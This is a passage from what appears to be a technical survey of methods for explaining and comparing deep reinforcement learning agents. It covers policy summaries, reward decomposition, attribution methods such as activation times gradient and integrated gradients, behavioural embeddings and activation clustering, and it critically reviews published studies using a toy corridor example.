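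Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, added a harder task. They trained deep networks to play Pac-Man and asked participants to describe an agent's strategy as well as choose between agents. Some participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and others saw clips of states sampled in proportion to how often they occur. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group did better on both tasks and was more satisfied.

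Huber and colleagues also gave some participants in each group saliency maps, to show some of the reasons for the agent's actions. In most cases the maps made no significant difference, though some evidence suggested they helped participants work out what information the agent relied on.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest two reasons. Details of a heat map are hard to make out in a moving video, and knowing which part of the screen mattered does not tell a layperson how it affected the decision. They replaced the maps with reward decomposition, in which the network learns a separate Q-function for each kind of reward c and acts on the sum:

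Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart of the separate values shows how much each type of reward contributes to the expected value of an action. One agent, Fast and Furious, drove on a simulated motorway and earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. If the bar for changing lanes is the tallest for an action in some state, the expected reward for changing lanes contributes most to that action's value.

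Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it prioritised neither. After screening, 127 people took part in the motorway study and 159 in a similar one with Pac-Man. Septon and colleagues randomly assigned them to see either HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly sampled states, with or without bars. The bars improved accuracy in both studies (p below 0.02 for the motorway and below 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), and with bars it made no significant difference overall in either study.

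HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when two rewards were nearly equal in importance. For Fast and Furious, the average success rates were as follows.

| What participants saw | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 0.18 | 0.03–0.33 |
| HIGHLIGHTS states | 0.26 | 0.10–0.42 |
| Random states with bars | 0.44 | 0.34–0.54 |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 0.55 | 0.41–0.69 |

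The last two intervals overlap a good deal, so the evidence that HIGHLIGHTS adds something to the bars is weak. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars also had an advantage because they show almost exactly the information needed to answer the question. The bars can't be used with an already trained network that has a single Q-function, because the network has to learn the separate values during training.

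Viewers draw conclusions from clips in different ways. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, chose examples from which a simulated viewer could best reconstruct the policy. One kind of simulated viewer copies the actions seen in similar states, and another infers the agent's goals and works out how the agent would pursue them. Reconstruction was worse when examples chosen for one kind of viewer were shown to the other. Human participants reasoned differently in different contexts, so a selection rule that works for one task may not work for another.

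Studies from 2025 continue to use small samples and older baselines. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks against a baseline, with 20 participants who each used both. Participants answered questions better with the new summaries and rated them slightly more complete (effect size |r| = 0.33), but their other ratings did not differ significantly. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

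### Sorting episodes by their measures

No user study has tested the deep-network version of the interestingness framework. Sequeira and colleagues (2022) and the 2023 IxDRL paper instead examine whether the measures can sort an agent's episodes by the conditions under which it does well or badly.

The 2022 experiment used a battle in StarCraft II. The agent starts with one of two kinds of infantry, Marines or Marauders, and must destroy an enemy command centre. It can gain siege tanks by capturing a factory, or aircraft called Banshees by capturing a starport. Banshees can fly over obstacles, and the command centre has no defence against aircraft. The starting units, obstacles and enemy numbers vary at random. The agent destroyed the command centre in 36% of 1,000 test episodes, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

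Each episode yields 13 time series: one each for value, goal conduciveness and incongruity, and five each for confidence and riskiness (one for each of four unit types, plus the average). Sequeira and colleagues compared episodes by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two series so that similar parts line up, then measures the remaining distance between them. They clustered the episodes by these distances. Eight clusters scored best on a standard index of cluster separation, but one contained a single episode, so they used the second-best division, which had seven.

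The clusters fell into two large groups, one for each kind of starting infantry. Average value was 0.04 and 0.00 in the two clusters where the agent obtained Banshees, and between −0.39 and −0.71 in the other five. Average confidence was between −0.37 and −0.25 in the three clusters where the agent obtained siege tanks, and above zero in the rest. In the siege-tank clusters, the agent's units ended up wandering the map, and Sequeira and colleagues conclude that it had not learned to use the tanks.

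The rules of the game independently support the Banshee result, because they make Banshees a winning advantage. The split by starting infantry is harder to interpret. The network gives orders to all four unit types, and its confidence scores for a type may change just because no such units are on the map. The clustering could then separate Marines from Marauders even if the agent fought equally well with both. Comparing the agent's win rates with each would show whether the starting infantry affects its competence.

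For the 2023 paper, Sequeira and Gervasio clustered 1,000 rollouts of a Breakout agent, each lasting until the agent lost a life. The rollouts varied greatly in length, so they described each one only by its average on each measure. The index was best at 14 clusters, but they chose five as a better illustration. They then looked up the score, length and remaining lives, which the clustering had not used.

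| Cluster | Rollouts | Lives left | Points scored | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 |
| 1 | 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 |
| 2 | 70 | 1.0 | 359 | 740 |
| 3 | 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 |
| 4 | 63 | 2.0 | 37 | 166 |

This is the best check in either paper. Clusters 0 and 1 both come from early in the game, and the measures separated rollouts where the agent scored heavily from rollouts where it soon lost a life. Clusters 2 and 4 are weaker evidence because the rollouts within each have identical scores and lengths. They are probably near-copies of one another, which almost any measure would group together.

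Average value was lowest in cluster 3, late in the game, but this doesn't necessarily mean the agent played poorly. Only bricks earn points in Breakout, so even a perfect player can expect little further reward when few bricks are left.

### A second model to find the causes

Both papers then examine which features of the StarCraft battle make a measure high or low. They describe each step by 529 readable features, such as the health of each force and its distance from the command centre. For each of the 13 measures, they train a separate XGBoost model to predict it from these features. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. SHAP then divides each prediction's difference from the average among the features.

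The value estimates depended most on the distance to the command centre and other enemies, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the centre. They were higher when the agent's own force was healthy and the enemy's was weak. This fits the aim of the battle, which suggests the estimates are sensible, but anyone who knew the rules would expect it.

The same method also works on a single moment. The agent was usually very confident in its orders to Banshees, but in one episode its confidence dropped sharply around step 85. The features with the largest SHAP scores were where the Banshees were heading and what the ground units were attacking. The replay showed the Banshees turning away from the command centre as the ground units began to fight enemy Marauders. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the Banshees had to help the ground troops, and suggest retraining the agent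 to keep its ground troops out of fights once it has Banshees.

The replay shows that these events happened together, but not that the fight caused the drop in confidence. Some of the 529 features describe the agent's own orders and movements, so a feature such as "the Banshees are no longer attacking the centre" may be a result of the agent's indecision rather than a reason for it. Rerunning the episode without the ground fight would be a better test of causation.

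### Objections and replies

**The agent's own errors.** Value, importance and incongruity all depend on the agent's estimates, which may be wrong, sometimes harmlessly. For example, Fear-water gave jumping into the river a far lower value than any other action, so importance would be high at the riverbank, and clips from there would show its fault. But the light agent's estimates could hide its fall. Combining the importance scores of several agents, as Amir and Amir suggest, may not help there, because agents trained with a working light may all make the same error.

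Clips chosen for being extreme can give a false picture of ordinary play, as the minima did in the Frogger study. Sequeira and Gervasio mainly address this by choosing varied clips or showing both ends of a scale. That worked well for frequent and infrequent situations, but mixing certain and uncertain executions gave a worse idea of the agents' levels than showing either alone. They also propose adding performance figures and short captions explaining what each clip is meant to show. A caption stating that an event occurred in 3 of 2,000 games would correct a false impression of how often it happens, which no choice of clips can do.

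*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in their most important states, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will look alike. It instead shows states where the two agents act differently, as Amir and Amir suggested. This compares the agents better, but it requires a second agent and reveals little about faults that both share.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that summaries do not suit tasks without visual input, such as those of a personal assistant. This objection applies more to video clips than to the measures, because the measures are numbers that an engineer can plot or cluster for any kind of input.

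**Errors in the second model.** SHAP explains XGBoost's predictions, which may differ from the measure it was trained to predict. Sequeira and Gervasio tested each model on steps held out from training, and did not interpret the models for goal conduciveness and incongruity because those models predicted poorly. But they split the data by step rather than by episode. Successive steps of a battle are very similar, so most test steps probably closely resembled steps in the training data, and the models may predict less accurately on new battles.

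Accurate predictions would not answer the question either. In the corridor, a model could predict importance perfectly from either the gap or the light, and SHAP would attribute the predictions to whichever one the model used. The same model would fit both agents, so its explanation would be wrong for at least one of them.

No measure can detect a state that is missing from the recordings. Researchers can record more varied episodes, as the StarCraft experiment did by randomising the units, obstacles and enemies, but this covers only the things they chose to vary. In the corridor, randomising the spacing between the gaps would produce endless new episodes, but the light would work in all of them. If the light also failed at random, the two agents would soon act differently, and clips of their disagreements would show the unlit gaps.

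## How can activations and gradients be combined to compare behaviour?

A reader can tell the gap agent from the light agent by their weights, (4, 0) and (0, 4). Networks with thousands of units are too large to compare this way, so they have to be summarised. One possible summary is a behavioural embedding, a vector that represents an agent's behaviour in a state, over an episode or overall. If similar behaviour gives nearby vectors, an engineer can find the episodes most like a known failure, group states by how the agent handles them, or check whether two training runs produced the same kind of agent.

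"Behaviour" can mean what an agent does or how it chooses its actions. An embedding captures one or the other depending on what goes into the vector.

### Rollouts, answers and weights

The most direct way to compare agents' behaviour is to compare their rollouts. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) maps each rollout to a point, such as its final state, its list of actions or its total reward. A policy usually produces many different rollouts, so its embedding is a distribution of points. The paper compares two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose one agent always gets a total reward of 10 and another gets 0 or 20 with equal chance. Their averages are equal, but the distance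 between their distributions is 10 because all the probability has to move by 10.

Many rollouts share the same final state or total reward, so a map that records only one of these can give two policies the same embedding even when their rollouts differ. This was acceptable to Pacchiano and colleagues because they wanted to steer training towards or away from certain behaviour and could choose a map that recorded what they cared about.

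A network can also learn to map rollouts to vectors. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to place two rollouts of the same policy close together and rollouts of different policies far apart. In the three-card game Kuhn poker, a simple classifier used these vectors to identify which of 500 agents had produced a new rollout. It was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead clusters pieces of rollouts into behaviours, such as moving down or refilling oxygen in the game Seaquest, then assigns each action to the behaviour that best predicts it.

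Rollouts differ partly because agents reach different states. Querying every agent in the same states removes this source of difference. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) uses the term "network fingerprint" for a policy's outputs in a set of probing states, which are learned along with the rest of the system. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022), a random policy could learn optimal behaviour from examples of how to act in just 3 learned states for one simulated robot and 5 for another. Adding states makes a fingerprint more informative but also longer, as *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) points out. For the corridor agents, the probing states would have to include an unlit gap or a false alarm.

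The weights determine an agent's action in every possible state, so they seem to avoid this problem. In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) trained 74,000 small networks to balance a pole on a cart. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each network's 212 weights to 32 numbers. New points in this space decoded to networks that could balance a pole to some extent. But when the autoencoder learned only from the best group, whose networks kept the pole up for 185 steps on average, the new networks managed 116. Chang and colleagues conclude that properties of behaviour do not directly match properties of the weights. The method also failed to scale to image classifiers with 21,840 weights. The original classifiers were all more than 95% accurate, but no decoded network got above 30%.

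Wang and colleagues tried to predict each poker policy's average winnings against a random opponent from its embedding. Compared with always guessing the average, vectors learned from rollouts cut the squared error by 71% in Kuhn poker and 28% in Leduc poker, a larger game. Vectors from a weight autoencoder cut it by 0% in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that similar weights are a poor guide to similar behaviour in games.

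The weight vectors may have failed partly because the autoencoder was trained on just 500 policies, each with over 130,000 weights. A version trained to reproduce each policy's actions from its weights did no better. Another possible reason is that most of the policies were random networks. However, in a smaller test on policies trained to play against one another, the weight vectors still failed and the rollout vectors still helped.

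Comparing weights can also mislead, because networks with different weights can behave identically. Changing the gap agent's first unit to ReLU(4 − 2g) doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weight to 2 keeps every score the same. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) notes that any network with a hidden layer has very many such equivalent settings, and that fingerprints are the same for all of them.

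### Activations, gradients and their product

Activations lie between weights and actions. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) groups rollouts by a policy's hidden-layer activity and finds modes such as a car accelerating for its final climb up a hill. An activation shows that the network has detected something, but this may not affect the network's output. At a gap with the light on, both corridor agents have activations (1, 1).

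Gradients with respect to activations have the opposite weakness. The gap agent's are (4, 0) at the gap and also (4, 0) on plain floor, so they show what would matter but not whether it is there. (Gradients with respect to the weights are another option. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) compares two inputs by how similarly the output responds to changes in the weights.)

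Multiplying the two covers both weaknesses. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a hidden layer and a set of states, and record the layer's activations a(s) in each state.
2. Choose an output z, such as the score for jumping.
3. Compute the gradient ∂z/∂a in each state, which takes one backward pass through the network.
4. Multiply the two vectors element by element: e(s) = a(s) ⊙ ∂z/∂a.
5. Keep one vector per state, or average over an episode or a whole set of states.
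6. Measure distances between the vectors, or cluster them.

| Agent | Activations at a lit gap | Gradients | Product at a lit gap | Product on plain floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap agent | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Light agent | (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Agent with weights (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The products distinguish the agents using only states from training, which neither the distilled programs nor the interestingness measures could do. This works because a gradient measures the effect of changing one neuron while the others stay fixed, even though the two neurons always switch on and off together in training. The agent with weights (2, 2), which no short program described correctly, also gets its own vector, halfway between the other two.

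Each entry of the product estimates how far z would fall if the corresponding neuron were switched off. In the corridor the estimate is exact, because z is a weighted sum of the activations. In larger networks it is an approximation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) tested it on an image classifier by removing filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern) one at a time and measuring the drop in the predicted label's score. Over 100 images, the drop had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient and only 0.07 with activation alone. The paper warns that this test favours the product, because removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient in one big step.

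If we double the activation of the gap agent's first unit and halve its outgoing weight, its gradient also halves, so the product stays at 4. Another advantage of the product over activation or gradient alone is therefore that it doesn't change when a unit is rescaled this way.

An agent's average vector depends on how often each situation occurs in the states used. If one step in ten is at a gap, the gap agent's average is (0.4, 0), and in a corridor with twice as many gaps it is (0.8, 0), although the agent has not changed. Using the same states for every agent avoids this. Cosine similarity also avoids it by comparing only the directions of the vectors, but it can't distinguish an agent that responds weakly to the gap from one that responds strongly. Opposite effects can also cancel out, so a neuron that adds 2 to the score in half the states and subtracts 2 in the other half averages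 zero, as if it did nothing. Clustering the separate states before averaging would show both effects.

No method that combines activations and gradients to compare whole agents seems to have become standard, but other work combines the two for different purposes. Grad-CAM draws heat maps by multiplying each activation map by its average gradient and adding up the results. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018) and *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) both apply it to agents. Grad-CAM sums over neurons and keeps image positions, so it shows where the evidence is, whereas an embedding sums over positions and keeps the neurons. The closest published method for whole networks is in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (Tang, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), which studies supervised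 models, not agents.

| Work | Activations | Gradients | What it compares or explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* | Yes | No | Rollouts of one policy |
| *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* | No | Of the output, by weight | Inputs to one network |
| Task2Vec, as Tang and colleagues describe it | No | Of log-probabilities, by weight | Tasks |
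| *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* | Yes | Of the mean action, by neuron | Regions of an image |
| Dhamdhere and colleagues | Yes | Of a label's score, by neuron | Neurons in one network |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Of the training loss, by neuron | Whole networks |

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses the size of gradients to find neurons that have lost the ability to learn. This statistic doesn't measure a neuron's effect on behaviour, because a neuron that can no longer learn may still be essential to what the agent does now.

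### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to a neuron's activation, so multiplying the two misestimates the effect of switching the neuron off if the gradient varies between the current activation and zero. Three agents that use both cues can illustrate this, two of them with an extra layer on top of n1 and n2. All three have a score of 2 at a lit gap and −2 on plain floor, so they act like the original agents in training.

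| Agent | Score z | Product at a lit gap | Integrated gradients at a lit gap | Chance of jumping at an unlit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the cues | 2·n1 + 2·n2 − 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.50 |
| Needs both cues | 4·ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1) − 2 | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | 0.12 |
| Needs either cue | 4·min(n1 + n2, 1) − 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 0.88 |

For the agent that needs both cues, the products add up to 8, although turning both neurons off would lower the score by only 4. For the agent that needs either cue, the products are zero. One cue is enough to bring the score to its maximum, so a small change in either has no effect, and the products don't show what raised the score. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the first problem overshooting and the second saturation.

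Integrated gradients fix the totals. The method starts from a baseline a′, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual activations a, averaging the gradient along the way:

e_i = (a_i − a′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂a_i (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over points on the line. For the agent that needs both cues, the gradient is 0 over the first half of the line and 4 over the second, so the average is 2. For the agent that needs either cue, it is 4 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is again 2. The entries always sum to z(a) − z(a′), the full change in the score.

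Integrated gradients give the correct totals and divide the credit among the neurons, but they do not record how the neurons combine. In the table, all three agents now have the vector (2, 2), though they behave very differently when the light fails. The plain product happens to separate these three agents, but for reasons that would be hard to interpret without knowing the formulas.

Dhamdhere and colleagues interpolate between inputs instead of between activations. They change a baseline input gradually into the actual one and add up the effect on the output that passes through each neuron, which they call the neuron's conductance. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that this is the same as integrating gradients at the hidden layer along the path that the activations follow as the input changes. Conductance had a lower correlation with the removal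 test than activation times gradient, 0.79 against 0.92. It did better when a new classifier was trained on only the 10 filters that scored highest for a set of image labels. Over four sets of five labels, the classifier was right 82% of the time with conductance, 76% with activation times gradient and 49% with activation alone. Neither test involved an agent, and choosing between the two methods looks less important than using either one instead of raw activations.

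The baseline should be chosen at least as carefully. For images, a common choice is a black picture. The equivalent in the corridor, an input of zeros, has g = 0, which puts the agent inside the gap, where n1 is 2. Moving from there to g = 1 lowers n1 and reduces the score by 4, so the gap agent's gap detector gets a conductance of −4, which wrongly suggests that it discourages jumping. With plain floor as the baseline, the detector gets +4.

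A baseline of zero activations can also miss a neuron whose inactivity causes the behaviour. When the light fails, the light agent walks because n2 is inactive, but its vector is (0, 0). Integrating from the activations at a lit gap, (1, 1), to those at an unlit one, (1, 0), gives (0, −4), which correctly attributes the missing jump to the light. With this baseline, the vector explains why the agent walks at the unlit gap but jumps at the lit one, rather than simply why it walks.

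Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, sharing out its score one layer at a time. In its simplest form, a neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where w_ij is the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, z_j is the total input to j, including its constant, and R_j is the relevance that j has already received. Each neuron thus gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer if one counts the share that goes to the constants.

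In ReLU networks, this simple rule gives exactly activation times gradient, including its faults. The agent that needs both cues gets (4, 4) again, with −4 assigned to the constant in its extra layer and −2 to the constant in the score. Other versions use different rules. If nothing is assigned to the constants, for example, the same agent gets (1, 1), which sums to its score of 2. Two papers using "relevance propagation" may therefore report different numbers for the same network, so comparing agents requires using the same rule for all of them.

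### The choice of output

Every vector so far explains the score for jumping. Another output can give a different vector for the same agent in the same state. Suppose the gap agent's network also estimates the value of a state, from the same two units, as V = 10 − n2. At a lit gap, its vector is (4, 0) if z is the score for jumping, and (0, −1) if z is V. Both are correct, because the agent uses the gap to decide and the light to predict how well it will do. An engineer who looked only at the value would conclude that the agent was a light agent.

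For the action itself, the score before conversion to a probability is a better choice than the probability, which saturates. At a score of 2, the slope of σ is 0.105, which turns the gap agent's (4, 0) into (0.42, 0). At a score of 10, the slope is about 0.00005, so the vector nearly vanishes when the agent is most certain. With several actions, the difference between the top two scores is often better than the top score alone, since a neuron that raises every score equally has no effect on what the agent does.

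If z is the log-probability of whichever action the agent happens to take, its gradients average to zero for any policy in any state. At a lit gap, for example, the slope with respect to the score is 0.12 when the agent jumps, which it does 88% of the time, and −0.88 when it walks, which it does 12% of the time. Tang and colleagues point out this problem for classifiers, and it applies equally to policies. They avoid it by averaging over a flattened version of the model's probabilities.

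Continuous actions have no separate scores, so the Gran Turismo study differentiates the mean of the policy's action distribution. Another option is to differentiate the expected return with respect to hidden activations, as *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) does.

### Swapping two neurons

If we exchange the gap agent's hidden units, so that n1 responds to the light and n2 to the gap, and change the outgoing weights from (4, 0) to (0, 4) to match, the agent behaves as before in every state. Its activations at a lit gap are still (1, 1), but its gradients are now (0, 4), and so is the elementwise product of its activations and gradients.

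That is also the light agent's vector, so by this measure the rearranged gap agent is identical to the light agent, which walks into unlit gaps, and as far from its twin as the light agent was. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation give the same result, because the error comes from comparing entry 1 of one network's vector with entry 1 of another's.

Training starts from random weights, so which neuron ends up in which role is arbitrary. The 30 hidden units of a pole-balancing network can be ordered in about 3 × 10³² ways. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with agents trained by several algorithms on the same games. They thought it unclear how to use an embedding from one agent's hidden layer to compare independent runs, even though the networks had nearly the same design. Instead, they plotted the agents' behaviour using the contents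 of the game's memory, whose 1,024 bits have the same meaning for every agent.

Within a single network, activation times gradient can safely compare two moments or two episodes, because neuron 17 is the same neuron in every state. For separately trained networks, one could try to pair up the neurons, as Chang and colleagues did by recording activations in 10,000 states and matching the hidden units whose activity was most highly correlated. This fails in the corridor's training states, where both units are on at gaps and off elsewhere, so every possible pair has a correlation of 1. Including unlit gaps and false alarms would settle the matching. But a one-to-one match may not exist, for example if one network detects gaps with a single unit and another splits this detection between two. Two other methods avoid matching.

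### Tracing back to the inputs

Inputs, unlike neurons, have the same meaning for every agent. Carrying the attribution through the hidden layer to the inputs gives a vector with one entry per input. For the corridor agents, integrating gradients from a baseline of plain floor (g = 3, p = 0) to a lit gap gives the gap agent 4 for g and 0 for p, and the light agent 0 for g and 4 for p. Swapping the gap agent's units leaves its values unchanged, as it should. The method doesn't need an unlit gap among the recorded states, because the path from the baseline passes through combinations of g and p that never occurred in training.

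Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for real agents with relevance propagation. They first share out the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, and keep the neurons that account for 90% of the relevance. For each of these they compute a relevance map of the input, then add up the relevance within labelled objects, such as the ball and the paddle in Pong. An object's entry in the agent's profile is

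h(o) = (1/N) Σ_s Σ_k R_k(s) · R_o^(k)(s)

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k to the output, R_o^(k) is the relevance of object o to neuron k, and N is the number of states, here 50. The sum over neurons makes their order irrelevant. Beylier and colleagues could therefore compare agents trained by four different algorithms, and they used the same states throughout, so that differences between profiles came from the networks.

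Their profile depends on a hand-written list of objects. If the list leaves out the warning light, no profile can show that an agent relies on it. Missing primitives cause the same weakness in a programming language. Every object must also appear in every state without overlapping another. Summing over neurons discards how the network gets from objects to actions, so two agents that give the ball equal weight but use it for different purposes can have the same profile. Beylier and colleagues add that a profile alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature. They combine profiles with tests of behaviour and repeat their main results with other attribution methods.

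### Comparing patterns of similarity

The other fix keeps the hidden layer but compares states within each agent before comparing the agents. For every pair of states, it computes the dot product of their vectors, e(s)·e(s′). Reordering the neurons reorders both vectors in the same way, so the dot product doesn't change. This gives each agent a square table of similarities between states, with the same layout for every agent.

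| Pair of states | Gap agent | Gap agent, units swapped | Light agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit gap with itself | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Lit gap with plain floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain floor with itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lit gap with unlit gap | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Unlit gap with itself | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The swap no longer matters, but the first three rows, the only ones available from training, are the same for the gap agent and the light agent. The agents differ only on the unlit gap, which is the same kind of situation as a lit gap for the gap agent and as plain floor for the light agent.

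To compare two tables K₁ and K₂ as a whole, one can treat each as a long list of numbers and take the cosine:

⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

This gives 1 for the two agents over the training states and 0.5 once the unlit gap is included. It is one of two scores that Tang and colleagues use, under the name centred kernel alignment. (If one first centres the vectors on their average, as the name implies, 0.5 becomes 0.25.)

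They build their tables differently from the one above, computing one table from activations and another from gradients, then multiplying the two entry by entry. The result doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, but it also no longer records which activation went with which gradient. With the gradient of the jump score, this method would give the gap agent and the light agent identical tables even with the unlit gap included, because both agents have the same activations there and each agent's gradient is the same everywhere. They actually use the gradient of the loss, which changes sign when the preferred action changes, so the tables differ and the score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

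The two agents also act differently at an unlit gap, though, so comparing their actions would have been enough. Similarity tables are more useful for agents that act alike in all the available states but group those states differently. For example, one network may use the same neurons for two kinds of obstacle, while another uses separate neurons for each.

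## What have activation and gradient methods found in trained agents?

Most studies examine one network at a time, which avoids having to match neurons between networks. Researchers record the network's activations while the agent plays, sort the moments into groups, and look for what the moments in each group have in common. Some use activations alone, while others add gradients or relevance to find which activations affect the output.

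The two corridor agents have the same activations in every training state, so grouping gives "jump" and "walk" for both, the same two groups that a list of their actions would give. Activations vary much more in larger networks, where the groups might show something that a viewer of the recordings would miss.

### Game states that networks treat alike

Mnih and colleagues in 2015 and Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor in 2016 used t-SNE to map the activations of DQNs trained on Atari games. t-SNE computes a probability for every pair of states, which is high if their activations are similar, then arranges the states on a plane so that the distances between them give nearly the same probabilities. States with similar screens tended to be close together. Zahavy and colleagues also defined features of each game by hand to help interpret the maps.

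Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, argue that because these Atari games have fixed scenes, the maps can't show whether a network groups states by what is happening or only by how similar the pixels are. They used four games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, and trained two extra components along with each agent. One compresses the activations for each state to a point on a plane, and the other places eight centres on the plane and assigns each state to the nearest. The agent receives the result as an extra input. Agents with these components scored about as well as ordinary ones.

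In the game Ninja, the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right. One of its clusters contained high jumps with the ledge below still in view, another contained walks along a ledge before a jump to a higher one, and a third contained the final approach to the mushroom. The agent entered this third cluster when the wall at the right-hand edge came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode with the wall in view but no mushroom, the agent stayed in this cluster while pacing back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

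Fifteen people watched clips grouped by cluster and rated, from 1 to 5, whether each cluster showed a single skill, whether the clips matched a written description, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5. No one rated clips grouped another way, such as by action, so it is hard to know how much the clusters contributed to these ratings.

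Zhang and colleagues found readable groups of states in an agent whose training encouraged such groups. They note that training the extra components with the agent makes the clusters denser, and their t-SNE map of an ordinary agent showed no clear clusters. The results therefore support a weaker claim than their conclusion that deep reinforcement learning groups states by meaning on its own.

### Strategies in a chase, phases in a flight

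Allen (2021), in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems*, studied an agent that chases a faster target with only uncertain measurements of the target's position. Allen recorded 702 outputs from the agent's two hidden layers, compressed them with UMAP (a mapping method similar in purpose to t-SNE) and clustered the result into 12 strategies. A journal article on the same work, *Uncovering Strategies and Commitment Through Machine Learning System Introspection* (2023), reports that the "head-on" and "L-shaped" strategies succeeded and occurred when starting conditions were favourable.

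Judging by eye, Allen found a map of activations more informative about who would win than a map of actions. The comparison is uneven because the actions consist only of changes in heading and acceleration, while the activations also carry information about where the target is. A fairer comparison would use a map of the agent's inputs and actions together.

Allen also defined a measure called commitment from how activations vary over the course of a game. Commitment was significantly higher in games the agent won, and every game with a score above −342 was a win. But commitment may not help the agent win. An easy starting position for the target might cause both the steady activations and the win, because the agent needs few changes of course. Comparing games with the same starting position would help separate the two explanations.

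Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, trained a simulated glider to circle in a thermal, a column of rising warm air, while the wind carried the thermal sideways. Clustering the hidden activations gave four groups. In the fully trained agent, three of these matched parts of each circle, as measured by the angle between the glider's direction and the wind:

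- from −100° to 90°, where 0° means straight into the wind
- from 90° to 180°, where 180° means straight downwind
- from 180° round to −100°

The fourth group appeared briefly at the start of a flight, while the glider searched for the thermal.

The wind angle is one of the agent's inputs, so the match could be trivial. Flato and colleagues therefore trained another agent without this input. It flew worse, but its activations formed similar clusters. This check is useful but incomplete, because the glider's other inputs, which include its speed, climb rate and bank angle over the last several seconds, also change as it circles in the wind. Clustering the inputs directly, or the activations of an untrained network on the same flights, would show how much of the pattern comes from learning.

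The clusters matched the wind angle more closely as training went on. However, the early, middle and late versions of the agent each flew their own routes, and the match may have improved simply because the agent flew more regular circles as it got better. Running all three networks on the same recorded flights would separate the change in the network from the change in the flying.

### Groups that come from the method

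A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the data contains any. Suppose activations are spread evenly along a line, with no gaps. The common algorithm k-means places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest, so it cuts the line into k equal pieces. The average squared distance from a point to its centre is proportional to 1/k²:

| Number of clusters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
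| Remaining error | 100% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 4% |

Allen used the elbow method to find an acceptable range for the number of clusters. The elbow is the point where this curve stops falling steeply. Here the method would give three or four clusters, although the line has none. The same could happen with the glider. Its angle to the wind changes smoothly as it circles, so its activations may form a continuous loop, and the three phases may be arcs of that loop with no real borders between them.

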